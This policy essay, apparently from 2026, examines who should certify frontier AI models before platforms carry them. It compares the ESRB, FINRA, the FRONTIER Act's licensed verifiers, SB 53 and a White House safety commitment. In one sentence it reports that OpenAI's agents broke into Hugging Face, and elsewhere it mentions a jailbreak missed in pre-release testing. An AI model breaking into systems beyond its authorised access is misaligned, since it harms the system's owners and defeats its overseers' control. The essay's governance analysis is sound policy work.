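The Act does not treat AI models as a separate category, but its rules can affect them through services the Commission has already designated. In January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings to specify how Google must give rival AI services the same access to Android phones that its own Gemini has. A chatbot might also qualify as a search engine or a virtual assistant, both of which the Act lists.

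Cloud computing is on the list too, but the Commission had designated no cloud service by November 2025, when it began investigating whether to designate Amazon's and Microsoft's. It aimed to finish within about a year. Designation might not stop Amazon from refusing a rival's model, because the rule on fair access covers app stores, search engines and social networks but not cloud services, and the ban on self-preferencing mainly concerns how prominently a platform displays products.

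### Making a certification rule easier to defend

Each platform should decide for itself whether to require a certificate, and stay free to change its mind. Platforms could still use the same certifier and get most of the benefit of a shared test. Felstead considers a similar arrangement for pausing AI development, in which each company signs its own contract with a common auditor. He finds it more defensible than a direct agreement between the companies, but still risky because one company's failed test would stop its competitors' work. A certificate requirement avoids that problem because a failed test would keep only the failing model off the platform.

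The certifier should publish its standard, keep competitors from voting on results and let developers appeal. Platforms could further reduce their legal risk by accepting certificates from any qualified certifier, because no single body could shut out a developer the way the gas association allegedly did. Platforms would have to check that the certifiers were equally strict, or developers would choose the most lenient one.

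The rule should cover only what safety requires. Platforms that discussed prices or launch dates while setting it would give a plaintiff evidence of a conspiracy. If they jointly adopted a yearly limit on new models, like Nintendo's limit of five games a year, a court could treat it as an agreement to limit output, which may be illegal whatever its purpose. Including tests that protect buyers would also help, because benefits to buyers are the easiest to defend under the rule of reason.

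A law requiring the certificate would remove most of the antitrust risk, because platforms that refused uncertified models would be obeying a statute rather than an agreement among themselves. Felstead considers legislation the cleanest solution for a pause in development, but also the least likely in the near term. By November, Amodei (2026) was proposing legislation himself in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, including requirements for testing and auditing.

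## Who should issue the certificate?

The best certifier would be an independent testing organisation that a government licenses and supervises. Platforms would refuse models without a certificate but would not evaluate them. The American games industry has divided the work similarly since 1994, when it set up a rating board. Console makers refuse games the board hasn't rated. Neither California's AI law nor the main AI bill in Congress requires an outsider to approve a model before its release.

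### How the games industry divided the work

In December 1993, US senators held hearings on violent video games, including *Mortal Kombat*, and threatened to legislate if the industry did not start rating its products. The publishers' trade association responded in 1994 by founding the Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB).

To get a rating for a boxed game, a publisher pays a fee, describes the content in a questionnaire and sends a video that includes the most extreme scenes. Trained raters watch the video and recommend an age category, such as E (everyone) or M (17 and over). A publisher that dislikes its rating can change the game and resubmit it, or appeal.

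The ESRB can't stop anyone from selling a game, and no federal law requires a rating. But Nintendo, Sony and Microsoft refuse games that are unrated or rated Adults Only, and most large shops have similar policies. Because the ESRB assigns the ratings, a console maker doesn't have to decide whether a scene is too violent for a 15-year-old. Nintendo's own games go to the same board as everyone else's, so Nintendo can't give itself a milder rating than a licensee would get.

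The board's best-known failure came to light in 2005. *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas* had an M rating, but its disc contained a sex scene that the developer had disabled but not deleted. Players released a modification that restored the scene. The board changed the rating to Adults Only, large shops stopped selling the game, and the publisher replaced it with a version without the scene. The board also told publishers to disclose locked content in future.

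Published model weights can similarly contain dangerous abilities behind safeguards that a little further training removes. The makers of *San Andreas* knew about the scene because they had made it, but an AI developer may not know what its model can do, so a certifier can't rely on the developer's answers to a questionnaire.

Mistakes in rating games also do less harm than mistakes in certifying AI models would, and the board rarely has to block a game. A violent game usually gets an M rating and goes on sale. A safety certifier would have to refuse some models outright, at great cost to their developers, and would face much more pressure to approve them.

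### Four kinds of certifier

| Certifier | Who pays | Who can refuse | Who hears appeals | What follows a refusal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The platform | The platform, or developers through fees | The platform | The platform, unless a law provides another route | The model stays off that platform |
| An industry body | Its member companies | The body | A panel of the body, then perhaps a government agency | Platforms that recognise the body refuse the model |
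| Private certifiers under public supervision | The developer, or all developers through a levy | Each certifier | The supervising agency, then a court | Platforms that require a certificate refuse the model |
| A state agency | Taxpayers, often with fees from developers | The agency | A tribunal or court | Selling the model is illegal |

Nintendo itself approved the games for its console. A refusal took effect at once because Nintendo also made the cartridges, but the licensee could appeal only to Nintendo. Nintendo had a conflict of interest because it sold games that competed with its licensees' games. A platform that certified other companies' AI models while offering its own would have the same conflict.

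An industry body or a private certifier depends on others to act on its decisions. A law could change that by making the certificate compulsory, so that a developer who was refused one could not get around the refusal by selling the model on its own website.

### A brokers' regulator for AI

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American brokers. Brokers who deal with the public must belong to FINRA, and it can expel them from the business. They can appeal to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the government agency that supervises FINRA, and then to a court.

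In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis suggests a body whose board includes independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Industry would provide most of the money, because skilled testers and large-scale computing are expensive. The body would set thresholds on a group of benchmarks, and any model above them would count as a frontier model, wherever its developer was based and whether or not its weights were open.

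At first, developers would voluntarily submit these models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. Hassabis does not explain who would decide when to make the tests mandatory or who would hear appeals.

Thirty days would give a team of 20 testers only about 3,400 working hours, and even the much longer testing of Anthropic's Fable missed a jailbreak. The body would therefore have to keep testing after release, and Hassabis expects developers to work with it on serious faults discovered later.

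Three policy specialists write in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that a body like FINRA could work. But they compare industry funding to companies paying agencies to rate their debt, which damaged public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA's public governors must outnumber its industry governors, but public governors can have conflicts of interest too.

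They also point out that FINRA has never produced a finding that was a national security secret. An AI testing body would soon produce such findings, and its access to every leading developer's unreleased models would make it a prime target for spies. Testers currently get access to one release at a time, and only when the developer agrees.

The main proposed remedy is that companies could pay for shared testing equipment, but only neutral funders would pay for defining "safe" and "tested". This division is sensible because a company gains much more from influencing the pass mark than from paying for the equipment.

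The idea has powerful supporters. OpenAI said on 15 September that it was developing the idea with Anthropic and Google, The Straits Times reported. The Council on Foreign Relations article cites a Bloomberg report that the White House was reviewing a similar plan in July, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent involved.

### The White House commitment

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page agreement. News reports call it both the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

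1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that staff fix the problems it reveals.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

The first two layers may not be enough. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about model security months before its agents broke into Hugging Face. An outside auditor would be harder to ignore, but the agreement doesn't let it stop a release. Trump called the commitment "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it.

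The agreement would also do little to make platforms enforce anything. Neither Amazon nor Microsoft signed it, although each runs a major catalogue of other companies' models. The four layers also concern a company's own controls, not which models it carries. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to set safety standards, and accepted that legislation might eventually make sense. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the agreement as a step towards self-regulation but notes that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

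Trump may yet create a government overseer. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety. Days later he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The Council on Foreign Relations article warns that a testing body could become an offshoot of the intelligence agencies, without their usual protections. That warning will be more pressing if Clayton's group ever tests models.

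### Licensed verifiers

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill, comes closest to private certification under public supervision. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which received it on 23 July. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would license independent verification organisations, or verifiers. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three tiers of developer, each with all the duties of the tiers below it.

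| Tier | Which developers | Main added duties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier | Those that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new frontier model; report serious incidents |
| Large | Frontier developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year |
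| Very large | Frontier developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Hire a licensed verifier for continuing assessment |

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, gives the verifier access to staff, systems and unredacted records. At least every six months, the verifier must send a report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't suppress a bad one. The developer then has 14 days to describe its repairs, and the verifier has another seven to judge whether they are adequate. If new evidence undermines an earlier finding, the verifier must report that within seven days.

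The verifier assesses the company's whole safety system and doesn't approve individual releases. A developer that releases a model every two months could release three between regular reports.

The standard is that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its expected catastrophic harm. This is close to the rule a public regulator would use, but it is very hard to apply. Suppose a model has expected benefits of $2 billion but could cause a $1 trillion disaster. If the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000, the expected harm is $1 billion and the model is acceptable, but at 3 in 1,000 the expected harm is $3 billion and it isn't. No existing test can reliably tell those probabilities apart.

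The developer also chooses and pays its verifier. The bill bars large developers from making an annual auditor's pay depend on the result, but it leaves most rules on verifiers' conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary. Even with fixed fees, a verifier might be lenient to keep a client.

A hypothetical verifier has five clients, each paying $4 million a year. If it fails one client and that client leaves, the verifier loses $4 million a year. If it passes the client improperly and the government revokes its licence, it loses all $20 million. Passing the client improperly is therefore more profitable, on average, if the chance of losing the licence is below 20 percent (4 ÷ 20). With only two clients, that threshold rises to 50 percent. Some verifiers might well have only one or two clients, since few companies would fall into the top tier.

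The bill contains some protection against this. The Under Secretary could order a fresh assessment to check a verifier's findings, and would have to revoke the licence of any verifier that lost its independence. Verifiers could also lose their licences if developers they had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, would report every year on verifiers' independence. But the bill also protects verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes, so an injured person would have to prove willful misconduct. The main deterrent would therefore be the threat of losing a licence. It would be better if the Under Secretary chose the verifier, because developers could not then threaten to take their business elsewhere.

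### Emergency orders

A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90. The Secretary would need a written finding to issue a final order and a new finding to renew it. Breaking an order could cost a developer $10 million per violation per day.

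These rules would have protected Anthropic much better than it was protected in June, when the government ordered it to restrict Fable without explaining the security concern. The Secretary would have to state the basis for an order and the conditions for lifting it. Unless the danger was too urgent, the developer would first get a chance to fix the problem. The developer could also ask for a fast hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

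The bill makes this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An official could still avoid these protections by citing a different reason, such as export controls.

### State approval and lighter rules

Geoffrey Hinton, an AI researcher who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, has called for an approval system for AI like the one for medicines. In the United States, a drug company must show the Food and Drug Administration that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it. The agency can refuse approval or withdraw it later.

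A government agency can stay under public control even if industry helps fund it. Drug companies' fees pay for much of the Food and Drug Administration's reviewing, but legislation governs those fees, and a company can't take its application to a more lenient American regulator. Slow review is a larger problem for AI, because a model may be out of date within months, while a medicine keeps the same formula through years of trials. Officials may also be too cautious, because the public blames them for a harmful approval but seldom notices the harm caused by a delay.

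California relies on disclosure instead. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report when they release a new frontier model. They must also report serious incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The FRONTIER Act would shorten that to 72 hours but would also stop states from imposing their own duties in this area.

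*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, explains the reasoning behind SB 53. AI changes so fast that early rules may be bad, but waiting could leave the public unprotected. California therefore lets developers design their own safeguards, makes them disclose their evidence, and has public bodies check it. Ziosi and colleagues regard this as a first step and want California to strengthen its capacity for independent evaluation. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

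Britain's AI Security Institute is a strong public tester, but it has no veto. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records an April question to the government about requiring independent assessments before companies develop AI with dangerous offensive abilities. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that regulators should deal with the vast majority of AI systems at the point of use, and described the institute's role as building evidence about the risks.

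British users could still lose models because of decisions made in Washington. Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* (2026) reports that a House of Commons committee gave this warning in July, after American restrictions showed that foreign powers could cut off access. An American certifier would affect people in many countries that had no say in its rules, which is a good reason to accept certificates from qualified certifiers abroad.

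### Which rules can block a release

| Rule or proposal | Status | Can it block a release? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White House commitment | Signed; voluntary | No |
| SB 53 | In force | No; the state can seek fines for breaches |
| FRONTIER Act | In committee | Only through an emergency order |
| Hassabis's body, first stage | Proposal | No |
| Hassabis's body, second stage | Proposal | Yes, in the United States |
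| Approval like that for medicines | Proposal | Yes |
| China's assessment and filing rules | In force | Yes, for the public services they cover |

Platforms could partly fill the gap in the American rules. If the FRONTIER Act passed, very large developers would have to publish a redacted copy of each verifier's report within 30 days. A cloud company could then refuse new models from any developer whose latest report found its safeguards inadequate, even if the danger was not urgent enough for an emergency order.

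### Would large companies control the certifier?

Critics fear regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. In early 2024, a House of Lords committee called this risk "real and growing" for AI, as SCL reported. Cohere's chief executive accused the leading American developers of forming a cartel. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected to who would write them.

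The companies behind the proposed industry body would provide most of its funding and, at first, help design its tests. They could favour tests they already run, or thresholds that suit their own release plans. A captured certifier could also be strict with newcomers and lenient with its founders.

The shortage of experts makes capture more likely even if nobody intends it. By the time Carnegie published its study of SB 53, one of the study's writers had moved to Anthropic, another had moved to the California office that receives incident reports, and one of its advisers had moved to OpenAI. A certifier that refused to hire anyone with industry experience would have few good testers to choose from. It could instead ban its staff from owning shares in AI companies and make them wait before joining a company they had assessed.

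A state agency can be influenced. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. That doesn't show the money affected any decision, but an agency whose head depended on the US president's favour would be open to such pressure.

An industry body can sometimes act against a powerful member. The ESRB changed the rating of *San Andreas*, which cost a leading publisher a great deal of money. But politicians were already demanding an investigation, and the board might have been more lenient without outside scrutiny. The public supervisor should provide that scrutiny for an AI certifier by retesting some models and publishing how often the certifier refused each company.

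### Could small and open-source developers afford it?

Both main American proposals try to spare small developers. Hassabis would exempt models below his capability thresholds, including those from start-ups and universities. According to a statement from the office of Rep. Obernolte, one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, the bill's heavier duties would apply only to developers that spend very large sums on AI, so smaller ones could focus on new technology.

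The bill's tiers are a poor measure of danger, though. A developer could spend $20 billion on AI and stay in the lowest tier if it had almost no revenue. Such a developer might be a well-funded company that gives its weights away, and its mistakes would be the hardest to reverse. The minimum of 10²⁶ operations could also exclude a dangerous model trained with less computing. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them, even though better training methods make capable models cheaper to produce.

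Hassabis's capability thresholds are better in this respect, because they would cover a cheap but dangerous model. A small developer with such a model should not be exempt, but it should not have to pay the full cost of testing. A levy on revenue could fund the certifier. If the certifier cost $300 million a year and the developers sharing the bill had combined revenue of $150 billion, each would pay 0.2 percent of its revenue. A developer with $10 million in revenue would pay $20,000, far less than the $500,000 evaluation in the earlier example.

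Certification would take time as well as money. Open-source developers often release models in quick succession and build on one another's work, so a 30-day wait would slow them down more than it would a company with a long sales campaign. The certifier could quickly approve altered versions of a certified model if a short test found no new dangerous ability. It would still have to be strict about the original release, because nobody can recall the weights once they are public.

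### Outsiders certify and platforms enforce

Certification and enforcement call for different abilities, so it makes sense to separate them. A certifier can employ specialists and test a model once on behalf of all platforms. A platform already deals with developers and can automatically check that the file it received is the one the certifier approved. The platform also loses its best excuse for rejecting a rival's safe model. China's app stores already enforce approvals that they don't grant, and American console makers have done so for thirty years.

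The combination needs a few rules to work. Developers should have to register each application with the supervising agency, so that they cannot quietly try other certifiers after a model fails. Appeals should go to the agency within a fixed time, and its decisions should be open to appeal in court. When a certifier withdraws a certificate, the agency should tell every platform at once and set a deadline for each to act. Otherwise, a platform that removed the model promptly would lose customers to one that waited.

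Without a law, however, the burden would fall mainly on small developers that depend on cloud catalogues, because OpenAI or Google could still sell uncertified models directly. This would give the largest companies the advantage that critics of certification fear, even if the certifier was fair. A law should therefore apply the same requirement to a developer's own service and to other companies' platforms, at least for the most capable models.

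Such a law looks unlikely in the United States for now. The ESRB's founders acted under a threat of legislation, but Duball reports that Trump still opposes a federal AI law and that Congress is at an impasse. But each platform can adopt the requirement on its own, within the limits of competition law. It could begin with models more capable than any it already carries, because a certificate would be most useful for those models and their developers could best afford one.
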